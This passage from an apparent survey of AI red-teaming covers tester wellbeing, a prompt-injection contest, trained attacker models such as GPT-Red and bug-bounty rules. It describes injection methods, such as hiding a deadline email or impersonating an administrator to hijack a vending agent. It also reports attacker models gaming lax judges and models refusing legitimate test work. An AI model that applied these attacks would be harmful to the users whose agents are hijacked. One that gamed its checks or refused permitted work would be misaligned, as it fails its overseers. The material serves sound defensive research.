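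Beginners need more help. Kim and colleagues gave their beginners a 20-minute introduction and six optional attack templates, with examples on unrelated subjects to avoid suggesting answers. Most participants kept the templates open throughout. They said the templates helped them develop a feel for the task, but they wanted examples about their own subject. Templates may also make everyone's attacks similar. The most popular one, a form of roleplay, appeared in 37 of the 82 attacks. One participant skipped the templates and looked up jailbreaking methods in academic papers.

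A session has to be long enough for people to learn. Most participants in Kim and colleagues' study struggled until their first success and then improved markedly, and 14 of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. A very short session with beginners may therefore measure mostly how quickly they learn.

Long exposure to disturbing material may harm people, however. *AURA* (Zhang, Amores and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 67 people who moderate content, label data or red-team AI systems. Those who spent more hours a week on such material, or more hours at a stretch, reported worse sleep. The correlations were moderate, at 0.36 and 0.43, and the survey can't show that exposure caused the worse sleep. Only nine respondents did any red-teaming, with a median of 15 hours a week and an hour and a half at a stretch. Several sessions of about an hour, spread over days, would give people time to improve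 without a long stretch of unpleasant reading.

Testers should record every attempt, including the failures. Without these, nobody can calculate a success rate or tell an area that withstood many attacks from one that nobody tried. Ahmad and colleagues ask for the prompt and reply or the full conversation, the type of problem, a rating of its severity and the tester's reasons for that rating. The record should also identify the model's version and settings, because developers change their models often and a finding may not apply to the next version. For an agent, the record should include every action it took as well as everything it wrote.

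Software can do much of the record-keeping. Kim and colleagues' participants used a browser extension to save each conversation, then marked the passages that had decided their rating. They could also rate a result as ambiguous, which recorded doubts that a yes-or-no form would have missed. They did this for about one attack in six, sometimes because the reply mixed harmful and harmless content, and sometimes because they suspected the prompt had asked for the stereotype too directly for the reply to count against the model.

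### Debriefing and protecting testers

A debrief lets an organiser ask about things that aren't in the records, such as an approach that looked promising when time ran out. It also helps people stop thinking like attackers, which some will struggle to do on their own.

Kim and colleagues measured participants' mood immediately before and after the task. The average rise in distress was 1.08 times the standard deviation of the individual changes, a large effect. Participants also felt worse about how other people regarded their group, though their personal self-esteem did not change significantly. Five of the 20 had reactions that worried the researchers, including a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that their future might not turn out well. The researchers had already excluded seven applicants who showed symptoms of trauma.

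Successful attacks could hurt participants, because the chatbot's insults sounded to some of them like what everyone secretly thought. One participant whose attacks all failed still felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to make the chatbot agree that people like him were inferior. But many participants were also proud of the work and wanted to continue, and none later reported lasting distress. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much of the change came from the subject matter and how much from 45 minutes of difficult work.

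Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teaming carries a risk that content moderation does not, because red-teamers have to think up cruel requests and keep pushing until the model complies, whereas moderators read what other people wrote. They cite an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a character in virtual reality. Participants knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress, though the reaction was weaker when they could only exchange text with her. The parallel is plausible, but the participants were not red-teamers. Some of the people Zhang and colleagues interviewed were red-teamers, and their accounts fit the argument. One read white supremacist blogs to learn how white supremacists write. The researchers found that the better people were at getting harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves.

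Ganguli and colleagues report that their crowdworkers generally enjoyed red-teaming, and some asked for more. They had warned people clearly that the content could be upsetting, told them to attempt only attacks they could tolerate, and suggested switching to other tasks between sessions. Those precautions may have helped, but people who disliked the work could also have left.

Most proposed protections come from other jobs. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers copy actors, who use routines to separate themselves from a role after a performance. A tester working from home could keep a separate computer profile for attacks and close it at the end of the day. Pendse and colleagues also recommend varied assignments, which some managers of social workers use to prevent exhaustion, and limits on exposure like those for people who work with radiation. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem*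 (2024) lists simpler measures, such as breaks, mood checks and the right to refuse a topic.

There is little direct evidence on which of these work. Zhang and colleagues asked people to rate their coping strategies out of five. Disconnecting from work scored highest at 4.1, followed by professional support, keeping a journal and distracting activities at 3.9. These ratings came mostly from moderators, and people may like a strategy that does them little good. All nine red-teamers had access to professional support, but only five had used it. One interviewee found it reassuring to use prompts from a prepared list, because someone else had thought of them. For hateful material in particular, a developer could have a program write the attacks and ask people only to judge the replies.

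Kim and colleagues offer a reasonable model for a small exercise. Participants knew what they might see before they agreed to take part, and could stop at any time with full pay; one finished ten minutes early. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. After the task, everyone rested for at least five minutes, with a guided breathing exercise. Participants then had an interview and debrief, and received contact details for free counselling. Because every participant had these protections, the study can't separate their effects, but they are a small burden compared with the risk.

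Confidentiality can make matters worse. Testers often sign agreements that forbid them to discuss what they found, and some may think they can't discuss how it affected them either. Pendse and colleagues suggest that testers from different companies could talk about their experiences without revealing any flaws. An organiser can make this easier by stating in the agreement that testers may talk about their wellbeing with anyone.

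### A full example: the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, a contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe, is an example of how organizers can combine these choices. Gray Swan hosted it with help from several AI developers and the British and American governments' AI institutes.

The exercise used a narrow threat model in which an attacker controls part of one item that an agent will read, such as an email or a code file, and wants the agent to take a specific harmful action without the user noticing. The organisers turned this into 41 scenarios. In 18, the agent used software tools for jobs such as shopping or home automation. In 15 it worked on code, and in eight it operated a computer by looking at the screen. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent email, and the attacker writes a marketing message meant to make the assistant mark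 an email about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary. The organisers used four scenarios as a trial and based their main results on the other 37.

Anyone could enter, and contestants chose which of the 13 models to attack. Because they might all have chosen the model with the weakest reputation, the platform gave the models random names, different for each contestant. It listed the names alphabetically and selected the first by default, so contestants were likely to start with different models. This appears to have worked, since most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers.

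Contestants could see the conversation and knew the target action, but they did not get the full definitions of the agent's tools. The organisers asked vendors to switch off any separate filters, and turned off extended reasoning for all but three models. The results therefore describe models under conditions that favoured the attacker, and a finished product with its filters on might resist attacks better.

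The platform recorded chats and submissions. In a chat, a contestant tried an attack and saw how the agent responded. If the attack seemed to work, the contestant could submit it for judging. A program then checked whether the agent had taken the harmful action, and a language model scored the agent's final reply from 0 to 10 on up to three criteria, which always included hiding the attack from the user. To pass, the reply had to clear a threshold of 7 on each criterion. In 32 scenarios an attack had to pass both checks, while seven scenarios used only the program and two used only the language model.

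The second judge, which checked the reply for concealment, considerably lowered the reported success rates. About 16% of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the program's check, which looked only for the harmful action. Only about 53% of those also passed the check on the reply, which brought the success rate down to 8.5%. For Claude Opus 4.5, about 24% of the attacks that passed the first check also passed the second. The exact figures depend partly on the threshold of 7, which the organisers chose from experience with earlier contests and did not tune on this one.

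The contestants succeeded 8,648 times, in 3.2% of their 271,588 chats and 12.8% of their submissions. The success rate per chat is closer to the effort an attacker needs, because the rate per submission depends heavily on when people chose to submit. Contestants saw the model's reply before deciding, and they submitted about a quarter of their chats. If they had been more selective, the rate per submission would have risen without any change in the models.

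The top 50 contestants, about 11% of the total, accounted for roughly 88% of the chats, the submissions and the successes. They averaged about 4,800 chats and 150 successes per person, compared with about 80 chats and two or three successes for everyone else. If the same 50 people led each count, which the paper does not state, their similar share of chats and successes suggests that they succeeded about as often per chat as other people did, and that they had more successes mainly because they kept going for more chats.

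Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. Four of these groups each came from a single contestant. The most widely successful one, which presented the agent's situation as a simulation, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. An organiser who picked 50 of the 464 contestants at random would expect to get only about five of the top 50, and could easily miss the person who found that attack. The number of testers is therefore a weak measure of an exercise unless the organiser also reports how much each tester did.

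The choice of target affected how well the attacks worked on other models. The researchers took 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and tried them on the others, where they worked 44% to 81% of the time. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus. This suggests that a developer who wants reusable attacks should have people target the most resistant model available, even though they will succeed less often. But 44 attacks is a small sample, and if a few people wrote most of them, the pattern may partly reflect their methods.

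The contest also drew so many attempts that the organisers judged each attack only once, and when they reran successful ones on the same model, many failed. In a smaller exercise, a team with a few hundred promising attacks can run each one ten times to find out which work reliably and which succeeded by chance.

### A shrinking pool of testers

If a few dozen people do most of the useful work, the number of such people matters. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, told Kahn in October 2026 that fewer people are now both able and willing to attack the leading models. When the company launched its first Arena in September 2024, most targets were chatbots. Contestants broke the weakest within minutes and could usually break the strongest within about a day. Developers have since made their models much harder to break, and many targets are now agents. Attacking an agent may involve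 planting hidden text on a website or posting images to a forum, and setting up such a test takes more technical knowledge than talking a chatbot into a forbidden answer.

This is one executive's account, and his company sells the services of skilled testers. Membership of the Arena's Discord channel, about 15,000 people, has not fallen, though Fredrikson said it would have without a lot of work to keep people interested. But membership is a poor measure of the pool he described, since most members may never attack anything. The account fits the results of HackerOne's contest, in which nearly all active players could solve the easy challenge but only a third could solve the hardest.

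Gray Swan responds by training newcomers. The Arena it relaunched that month has beginners' challenges that stay open between major competitions, certificates people can show employers, and a way for the best participants to join paid or private work for the company's clients. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate without a technical background could become fairly competent without years of experience. A developer that tests regularly could do something similar on a smaller scale by keeping in touch with the people who found the most last time and pairing each with a beginner.

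## Using language models as attackers

A contest depends heavily on the few participants who keep attacking. A language model can run several hundred attacks in an afternoon, so it can do much of the repetitive work if its attacks are good enough.

Most attacker models work in a loop. The attacker proposes an attack, a program runs it on the target, a judge scores the result, and the attacker revises the attack. Nasr and colleagues' search program worked this way.

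While developing GPT-Red, OpenAI's trained attacker, Wallace and colleagues tested whether an ordinary prompted model attacks better when it can see how the target responds. They gave the model a fixed number of queries and had it either make each attempt independently or edit its attack after seeing the target's previous response. They counted a problem as broken if at least one attack worked. Revising attacks broke more problems than independent attempts did with the same number of queries, especially when that number was large. A developer who reports "1,000 automated attacks" should therefore say whether the attacker could use the target's responses to revise its attacks.

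### Three ways to build an attacker

The simplest way to use a language model as an attacker is to prompt an existing one. Help Net Security's *AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested* describes one such agent, from the security firm Dreadnode. A person states a goal in ordinary language, and the agent picks from a catalogue of known attack methods, changes the wording or format, runs the attacks and has a model score the replies. The only reward is this score, which can guide the next attempt but doesn't alter the agent's underlying model, so a new run starts with no more skill than the last one did.

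In a demonstration, one operator used the agent to run 674 attacks on Llama Scout, an open model from Meta, in about three hours. The attacks covered 68 goals, and the success rate was 85%. The result is better evidence of the agent's speed than of its strength, because Llama Scout is a mid-sized model from April 2025. Moonshot AI's Kimi 2.5 both wrote and judged the attacks. Dreadnode acknowledges that a comprehensive assessment would take days.

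Evolutionary search starts with a set of seed requests, which a model called the mutator rewrites. A judge gives each new version a fitness score, and the program keeps the better ones for further rewriting. This score is the reward, but it only selects attacks and doesn't change the mutator. *PersonaTeaming* (Deng, Jha and colleagues, 2026) builds on a program of this kind called RainbowPlus, which prompts the mutator for particular combinations of risk category and attack style. This makes the search explore a whole grid of possibilities instead of only the most promising ones. But someone has to define the grid in advance, and the search can easily miss an attack that fits none of its categories.

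Reinforcement learning changes the attacker itself. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, used about the simplest reward possible: 1 if an attack succeeded and 0 if it failed. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for the same forbidden behaviour, and the training program compared each one with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + η)

Here rᵢ is the reward for attack i, r̄ is the group's average reward, σ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and η is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If four of the 16 attacks succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success gets a value of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training then makes attacks like the successful ones more likely and attacks like the failures less likely.

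If all 16 attacks in a group succeed, or all 16 fail, every value is zero and the attacker learns nothing from the group. A target can therefore be too strong or too weak to learn from. The share of groups with both successes and failures rose from 39% early in Tava's training to 89% by the end.

### Training for goals the attacker has never seen

A trained attacker tends to be good only at what its judge rewarded. Many earlier systems used classifiers of offensive or dangerous content as judges. These classifiers are little help to a developer who wants to know whether a coding assistant will write malware. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, NVIDIA researchers tried to build an attacker that could accept a new goal in ordinary language, without a specialised judge for that goal.

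For each goal, a large model produced specific examples, ways of disguising the request, and five yes-or-no questions for judging the target's reply. A program combined these into 36,220 sets of instructions for training. A much smaller model, Qwen3-8B, followed the instructions and wrote the attacks. In the best version, it received a reward of −0.2 for output that contained no readable attack, 0 for an attack that failed, and 1 for a success. The small penalty discouraged it from producing output that the program couldn't use.

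The best attacker succeeded 85% of the time on the goals it was trained on, which were mostly kinds of abusive content, compared with 33.9% for Qwen3-8B before training. It succeeded 29.4% of the time on new goals, such as producing malware or code that relies on nonexistent software packages, compared with 20.9% before training. A version trained against a different target reached 37.8% on the new goals.

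Some of the skill carried over, but much less than one might expect from the first result. However, the two results are not directly comparable, because a model judged the practised goals using the five questions, while programs that look for set patterns judged the new ones. For some new goals, the attacker scored zero both before and after training because the generated instructions had drifted away from those patterns. Evaluators should compare the instructions with the scoring rule before concluding that a target resisted a new kind of attack.

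Longer training didn't always help either. Success on the practised goals was highest after three passes through the training data, but success on some new goals peaked earlier. More training may therefore improve an attacker's results on the developer's test set while making it worse at finding the unfamiliar problems it was meant to find.

### GPT-Red

The largest published attempt to train an attacker is GPT-Red, which Wallace and colleagues described in July 2026. OpenAI started with GPT-5.5, its best model at the time, and trained it mainly to write prompt injections. The training used about as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for the company's recent commercial models.

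GPT-Red has two tools. One is a terminal, where it can write and edit attacks or run code that generates them. The other runs a draft on the target and returns what the target did, along with feedback from judges. The basic training process goes like this:

1. A program chooses a task, a target model, and one place where an outsider could have planted text, such as the body of an email.
2. It gives GPT-Red a harmful goal, such as making the target send private data to a stranger. GPT-Red usually also sees the user's latest message and the original text it may change.
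3. GPT-Red tries drafts on the target and submits one final attack.
4. Automatic checks decide whether the attack is valid. An invalid attack earns nothing.
5. The program inserts a valid attack, and the target continues its task.
6. GPT-Red earns a reward if the target carries out the harmful goal. The target earns one for resisting the attack and completing the user's task.

Training then updates both models, which is why the method is called self-play. As the target learns to resist one attack, GPT-Red has to find another. The target also needs to be rewarded for finishing its task, because otherwise it could resist every attack by refusing to do anything, which would make it useless.

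The validity checks prevent GPT-Red from winning in ways a real attacker couldn't. GPT-Red can change one tool's response or a few ordinary files, but not the user's standing instructions to the agent. Sometimes the attack must also fit a particular format or length. For jailbreaks, the checks reject requests that already contain the forbidden material and only ask for a translation or similar change, because the answer would give the user nothing new. They also reject attacks that don't resemble a plausible conversation.

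GPT-Red still has advantages over many attackers. It can sometimes see everything the target did after reading the attack, and it can often see the probabilities the target assigned to each fragment of text. An outsider attacking someone else's email assistant would normally see neither. These advantages help it find flaws, but success rates obtained with them don't measure a stranger's chance of success.

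In smaller experiments, Wallace and colleagues saw the two models adapt to each other. The attacker's success rate rose when it found a new approach, fell as the target learned to resist it, and rose again when the attacker found another. Later versions of the attacker were generally better at breaking both old and new versions of the target. When the researchers trained only the attacker, it became good mainly at beating the target it had trained against.

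### How GPT-Red compares with people

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with people on scenarios from the late-2025 contest that Dziemian and colleagues ran. They replaced the contestants' attacks with new ones written by models, and tested these on GPT-5.1. With a single attempt and without testing drafts, GPT-5.5 roughly matched the contestants' average success rate. It did significantly better when it could try drafts on the target. GPT-Red did best, and substantially outperformed the contestants.

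This is strong evidence that a model can now do much of what a typical contestant did, which strengthens the case for running automated attacks first. It is weaker evidence about the best contestants or the whole crowd because an average, unlike Nasr and colleagues' comparison, doesn't show how many scenarios at least one person could break.

The comparison also couldn't test the caveat in Wallace and colleagues' footnote, that people may still find new scenarios or classes of attack, because the contest's organisers had already decided what could go wrong. OpenAI trained the attacker, owned the target and ran the comparison. It had trained GPT-Red against a range of its earlier models, so part of GPT-Red's lead may come from prior exposure to how OpenAI's models behave. A test by outsiders on another company's models would be more convincing.

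Two further tests were closer to real use. In the first, GPT-Red attacked an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then achieved all three of its goals against the real agent: cutting an expensive item's price to 50 cents, getting the agent to order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancelling another customer's order. It did this by posing as a trusted administrator.

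The second test used ten data-theft scenarios that GPT-Red hadn't trained on, with a coding agent as the target. GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each made three runs and could carry lessons from one scenario to the next. They made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks. A prompted model may therefore be enough for a developer with a weak target. The expensive training appears to be worthwhile mainly when the easy attacks have stopped working.

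GPT-Red's success rate on the contest scenarios fell below 4% against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained partly on GPT-Red's attacks. GPT-5.6 also resisted the contestants' old attacks when OpenAI replayed them. GPT-Red's low success rate is encouraging, but it mostly measures resistance to an attacker used in GPT-5.6's training. A developer that trains a model with one attacker should also test it with a different one.

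GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that use images, multi-turn attacks, and jailbreaks for forbidden content. Its results on prompt injection are therefore weak evidence of whether it could replace a biologist trying to get dangerous advice from a chatbot.

### Loss of variety

Rewarding an attacker model only for success does not encourage it to find new kinds of attack. In an early example, Perez and colleagues' attacker kept repeating one approach. Tava, at Microsoft, measured the problem while training an attacker and a target against each other.

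Before training and after each update, the attacker wrote eight attacks for each of 26 forbidden behaviours. A separate model converted every attack into a list of numbers, arranged so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. Tava could then calculate how far apart two attacks were. Attack diversity retention (ADR) compares this spread with the spread before training:

ADR(u) = Σ d_b(u) / Σ d_b(0)

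Here, d_b(u) is the average distance between pairs of valid attacks on behaviour b after u updates, and d_b(0) is the same average for the untrained attacker. The sums cover all behaviours with at least two valid attacks both before training and after u updates. An ADR of 1 means the attacks are as varied as they were at the start, and 0.75 means their spread has fallen by a quarter.

After 24 updates, the three runs had ADRs of 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. Over those updates, the attacker's first attempt went from succeeding on 4% or less of behaviours to succeeding on 85%, 58% and 77%. Anyone who looked only at the success rate would have thought the attacker was simply getting better.

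The loss of variety began only after some training. In two runs, ADR first rose well above 1, and it fell below 0.75 only after ten or more updates. The attacker came to favour hypothetical framing, which presents a forbidden request as fiction or a thought experiment. This accounted for 14% of successful attacks in the first three updates and 63% in the last three. By the end, 79% of the successes in one run used hypothetical framing, while those in another were spread over four main types of attack. Training several attackers separately may therefore give more variety than training one for longer.

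Tava's figures probably overstate the narrowing somewhat, because the attacks grew longer during training and longer texts tend to look more alike by this measure. Comparing attacks of similar length raised the final ADRs to between 0.68 and 0.72. Tava also decided when to stop after seeing results close to the required threshold, which makes the findings look more certain than they are. Without a second group of attackers trained in another way, the experiment can't show whether the reward, the changing target or something else caused the narrowing.

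An attacker model that settles on one kind of attack can mislead a developer. A target model trained on those attacks may learn to resist that kind and little else. A test may also report hundreds of successes that all exploit the same flaw, as happens when contestants reuse a method that worked.

### Keeping attacks varied

Wallace and colleagues tried to keep GPT-Red's attacks varied by training it against many targets. In early experiments with only one target, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. An attacker with several targets, each resistant to different things, has to find the current target's weakness. When the researchers trained an early version against nine targets, attacks that beat one often failed against others. This suggests the attacker was adapting to each target, though the attacks may also have failed because small details of the wording mattered.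 For the final GPT-Red, the researchers report only their own impression that the attacks were diverse and give no figure comparable to ADR.

An alternative is to reward variety directly. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, a paper from NVIDIA, added a bonus for attacks that differed from those the untrained model wrote. With one set of training choices, this produced more varied attacks and more success on new goals, but slightly less success on the goals used in training. With another set, the training collapsed and the attacker became nearly useless. The researchers gave the bonus and the original reward equal weight and lacked the computing power to try other weightings.

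Even without the bonus, their trained attackers were only slightly less varied than the original model, and the more successful ones tended to be more varied. One possible reason is that their instructions supplied a different example and disguise each time, whereas Tava deliberately left the choice of strategy to the attacker. If that explains the difference, a developer could preserve a good deal of variety by changing the instructions, which is easier and safer than adjusting the reward.

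Deng and colleagues varied the instructions by assigning personas to the mutator, each a short description of the person supposedly making the request. Some were experts with a motive, such as a political strategist, and others were ordinary users, such as a yoga instructor. The program could also write a new persona to suit each request. It then had a model rate the new persona and the current one from 0 to 1, and kept the higher-rated one, or the new one if they tied.

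The table gives results, averaged over six targets, for five of the nine versions tested. The diversity score falls as attacks repeat more of the same words.

| Version | Attack success rate | Diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| RainbowPlus without personas | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| One expert persona (a historical revisionist) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| One ordinary-user persona (a yoga instructor) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
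| Generated expert personas | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Generated ordinary-user personas | 16.0% | 0.670 |

The historical revisionist persona had the highest success rate but made the attacks slightly more repetitive, since they all shared one character's concerns. Generated experts improved both the success rate and the variety of attacks. Deng and colleagues suggest that a stated motive helps an attack succeed, while details of someone's daily life mainly add variety.

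These gains may not carry over to current systems, because the targets, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, are now old. GPT-4o also both wrote the attacks and judged them. The diversity score counts words, so the same trick phrased in different words would score as two different attacks, and the score can't be compared with ADR. Personas can turn into stereotypes. A practitioner who tried the system said that most of the attacks sounded like outsiders describing a group. For harms that depend on a group's own experience, such as those the South Korean students looked for, a generated persona is a poor substitute for a member of the group.

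### Attackers that exploit the scoring rule

Training makes an attacker better at whatever the judge measures, which may not be what the developer wanted. In an early experiment for *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, an attacker had to make a target write malware. The judge was a program that checked only whether the reply contained code, because there is no reliable automatic way to tell malware from legitimate software. The attacker learned to ask for a "script for security purposes". The target often supplied code, which earned the attacker full reward whether or not it was harmful.

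Wallace and colleagues found similar behaviour in their attackers. In one test, the target was instructed never to use emojis, symbols or pictograms. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the reply as a violation. A person would probably have said the target had done nothing wrong. The researchers say their attacker models often exploited ambiguous cases like this.

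A more demanding judge helps reduce this kind of cheating. The NVIDIA researchers found no significant examples of it after they switched to many goals, with a list of questions for each. They also used different judges for training and for the final test on new goals. This was sensible because an attack that depends on a quirk of one judge is less likely to work on another.

The final judges still made mistakes in both directions. The malware detector missed code in some programming languages, so it recorded some successful attacks as failures. It also counted as successes some replies in which the target refused the actual request but wrote code for something related.

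The practical remedy is to have people read a random sample of the results. Suppose an attacker's recorded success rate is 30%, and a reviewer finds that ten of 50 randomly chosen successes are spurious. A better estimate is 24%, but this leaves out any successes that the judge missed, so the reviewer should read some of the failures too. Help Net Security notes that when tools produce long lists of "critical" findings, some may come from scoring errors. As attacks become cheaper to run, checking the results becomes the main expense.

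### Attackers that refuse to attack

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and a request to write a jailbreak often looks like one. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports that in preliminary tests, GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks. GPT-4 is an old model, so the figure doesn't describe current ones, but the problem persists. Raja Sekhar Rao Dheekonda, who helped create Dreadnode's agent, told Help Net Security that the model running the agent sometimes refuses legitimate test work because it interprets the tester's goal as harmful.

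An attacker model's refusals can make a target look safer than it is. If the attacker refuses to write 85 of 100 requested attacks and six of the other 15 succeed, the success rate is 6% of requests but 40% of actual attacks. A report should give the number of refusals separately. Tava used a filter that marked an attack as invalid if it began with a stock refusal, and required at least 90% of the behaviours to have attacks before accepting a result.

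The gaps are also unlikely to be random. According to Dheekonda, models with strong safety training refuse to write attacks on sensitive subjects such as self-harm or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An automated test could therefore cover insults thoroughly but include almost no attacks about weapons. Reporting the success rate and the number of real attempts for each subject would reveal this.

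Self-play training can make an attacker model refuse to attack. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) describes a method in which one model plays both attacker and target, so learning to refuse as the target can also affect how it behaves as the attacker. With a small Llama 3.1 model, the attacker refused 25.3% of the time. The rate fell to 7.2% when the researchers started from a version with its refusals largely removed, and they saw no such refusals with Qwen models.

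Developers have several ways around an attacker model's refusals. Dreadnode chose Kimi 2.5 for its demonstration because other models refused the task. For some experiments, OpenAI used an internal "helpful-only" model, which follows requests without the usual refusals. *ADVERSA* trained its own attacker from a Llama model in about ten hours on a single graphics processor. The attacker still sometimes refused or lost track of its goal in longer conversations, perhaps because its training examples had been single messages.

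Developers don't always need to remove a model's refusals before training it to attack. NVIDIA's researchers began with an ordinary safety-trained model, and reinforcement learning still made it a better attacker. A willing and capable attacker is dangerous if it leaks, however a developer obtains it. Tava kept the trained attackers and their attacks private, tested no live products, restricted outgoing network connections and included a switch to stop the experiment. Those are reasonable minimum precautions for anyone training an attacker, and a stronger attacker would require more.

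### Human and model teams

In a mixed team, people choose the goals and strategies, and models write and test the variations. *Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (2026) finds that relatively few studies have tried to assist human testers instead of replacing them, and that those studies give little guidance on how to divide the work.

The usual division of work between people and models is plausible. Wallace and colleagues found that they could easily steer GPT-Red with a few examples or a general strategy, so a person with an idea doesn't have to write every version of it. Dheekonda thinks that skilled people are still better than Dreadnode's agent at long chains of reasoning, manipulation that depends heavily on context, and attacks on new kinds of system that few people have attacked, but Dreadnode has not formally compared its agent with experts.

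The most detailed evidence on how people work with an attacker model comes from Deng and colleagues, who watched 11 industry practitioners use their system. Each practitioner spent about ten minutes rewriting attacks by hand and another ten using a list of risk categories and attack styles. They then had about half an hour to write personas, see the attacks the model produced from them, and edit the results. The model also suggested further changes.

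All of the practitioners said the model had developed their own personas in ways they wouldn't have thought of. Several found its suggestions most useful for breaking out of repetitive thinking, even when they didn't follow them. One used a suggestion about a character's technical skill as the starting point for their own story, about a researcher who lacked technical support and faced an urgent deadline, and the attack worked.

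Personas may also make the work less unpleasant. Practitioners were less willing to make a request more harmful when the persona was themselves. One said that writing as "I" felt too close, while a fictional character made the task feel more like an experiment. This fits Pendse and colleagues' suggestion that testers should separate themselves from the roles they play, although Deng and colleagues did not measure distress.

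Practitioners' successes correlated positively with the number of edits they made to the model's attacks (0.79) and negatively with the number of personas they wrote (−0.68). One person wrote four personas, made nine edits and succeeded four times, while the person who wrote the most personas made three edits and never succeeded. This may mean that refining a promising attack is a better use of time than starting again. With only 11 people, though, it could also mean that those who were making progress kept editing and those who were stuck kept writing new personas.

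The study doesn't measure the benefit of a mixed team. The practitioners all used the methods in the same order, so they had already practised when they reached the personas, and the persona session was three times as long as either of the others. The researchers also didn't compare the practitioners with the model working alone. The earlier data from Crucible, where people who mixed manual and automated work did worse than those who only automated, have selection problems. The NVIDIA researchers left it to future work to test whether their attacker helps human testers. The case for mixed teams therefore rests on plausible reasoning and testers' impressions, not on a measured improvement over people or models alone.

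A developer can still organise a mixed exercise to produce better evidence. For the email assistant that must not forward invoices, the attacker model could run overnight while a program checked whether any invoice had left the account. The next day, a tester would group the successful attacks by the weakness they exploited, discard any that only fooled the judge, and choose an approach the model hadn't tried. If the records also show who or what first proposed each approach, the developer will know after a few rounds which flaws it would have missed without the tester.

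## Setting bounty rules and judging reports

A developer running a bounty has to decide in advance what people may attack, what counts as success and how it will check reports. It can work through a doubtful result with an in-house tester, but bounty reports come from strangers who expect money, and the developer will have to reject most of those reports.

### Writing the scope

Suppose a company opens a bounty on the email assistant that must not forward invoices. If it asks for "safety problems", it will get reports of rude replies, wrong dates and a few real hijacks, and most of the people it turns down will have grounds to complain. A better rule might specify that the attacker controls one incoming email, and that the user has a new account with default settings and asks for a summary of unread mail. The attack would succeed if, in at least half of the company's own test runs, the assistant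 sent an invoice to an outside address without asking the user.

Testing on a new account matters because earlier messages or saved preferences could make the assistant easier to hijack. Judging a report by the company's own runs prevents a reporter from qualifying by trying an attack 50 times and submitting the one recording where it worked.

OpenAI applies the same 50% threshold to agent hijacks in the Safety Bug Bounty it opened in March 2026. The hijacked agent has to do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information. For other harmful actions by an agent, the reporter must show that the harm is plausible and material, which leaves much more to the reviewer's judgment. The programme also covers leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information and ways to get around its account bans.

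General jailbreaks don't qualify for OpenAI's program, though OpenAI may still pay for an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. Google excludes jailbreaks too, and *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* explains that a jailbreak typically affects only the session of the user who wrote it, which makes its impact hard to assess. Google pays the first person to report a flaw, but that rule is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether two jailbreaks are the same, and there may be infinitely many of them.

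The point about sessions is reasonable for insults, which only the person who asked for them will read. It is weak for weapons advice, where the user is the attacker and the victims may never have used the product. The other two points are good reasons not to pay for every jailbreak, but a developer can address them by paying only for universal ones.

In its continuing model safety bounty, Anthropic asks for a technique that works reliably whatever the question. Participants must first be accepted, and then get free access to a version that matches the company's most advanced released model and its current classifiers. Anthropic sometimes runs narrower programmes to test classifiers it hopes to launch.

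| Programme | What qualifies | Jailbreaks for forbidden content |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | An agent hijack that works at least half the time, and other listed kinds of abuse | Excluded |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | One prompt that gets a model through a fixed set of biology questions | The purpose of the programme, for accepted applicants |
| Google's AI bounty | Attacks that alter or steal a victim's data, among others | Excluded |
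| Anthropic's model safety bounty | A universal jailbreak | The purpose of the programme, for accepted applicants |

Scope also has to account for differences between products. According to SecurityWeek, Google's October 2025 rules sort its AI products into three tiers, so an attack that changes a victim's data can earn more in the Gemini app than in AI Studio, a tool for developers. An attack on a product with few users puts fewer people at risk, even if it is just as clever.

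Two of Google's older exclusions are worth copying. Google (2023) would not pay for issues it already knew about, or for harmful uses of AI that other tools already made possible. For example, it would not pay someone for using AI to find a flaw in open-source software that public analysis tools could find, or to answer a harmful question when the answer was already online. This saves a developer from paying for transcripts that look alarming but give an attacker nothing new.

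### Defining a universal jailbreak

No one can test a jailbreak on every forbidden question, so a developer has to choose a sample. In the original rules for its GPT-5.5 bounty, OpenAI asked for a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of its biology questions in a new conversation without setting off moderation. The prompt therefore had to get past the model's training and the moderation in the same attempt, as a real attacker would. Only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's coding application, was in scope.

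Requiring a single prompt makes judging easier but appears to exclude attacks that build up over a conversation. Such attacks are common, and Li and colleagues' testers relied on them heavily. OpenAI could give smaller awards for partial wins at its discretion, but a tester with a good multi-turn method couldn't count on receiving one.

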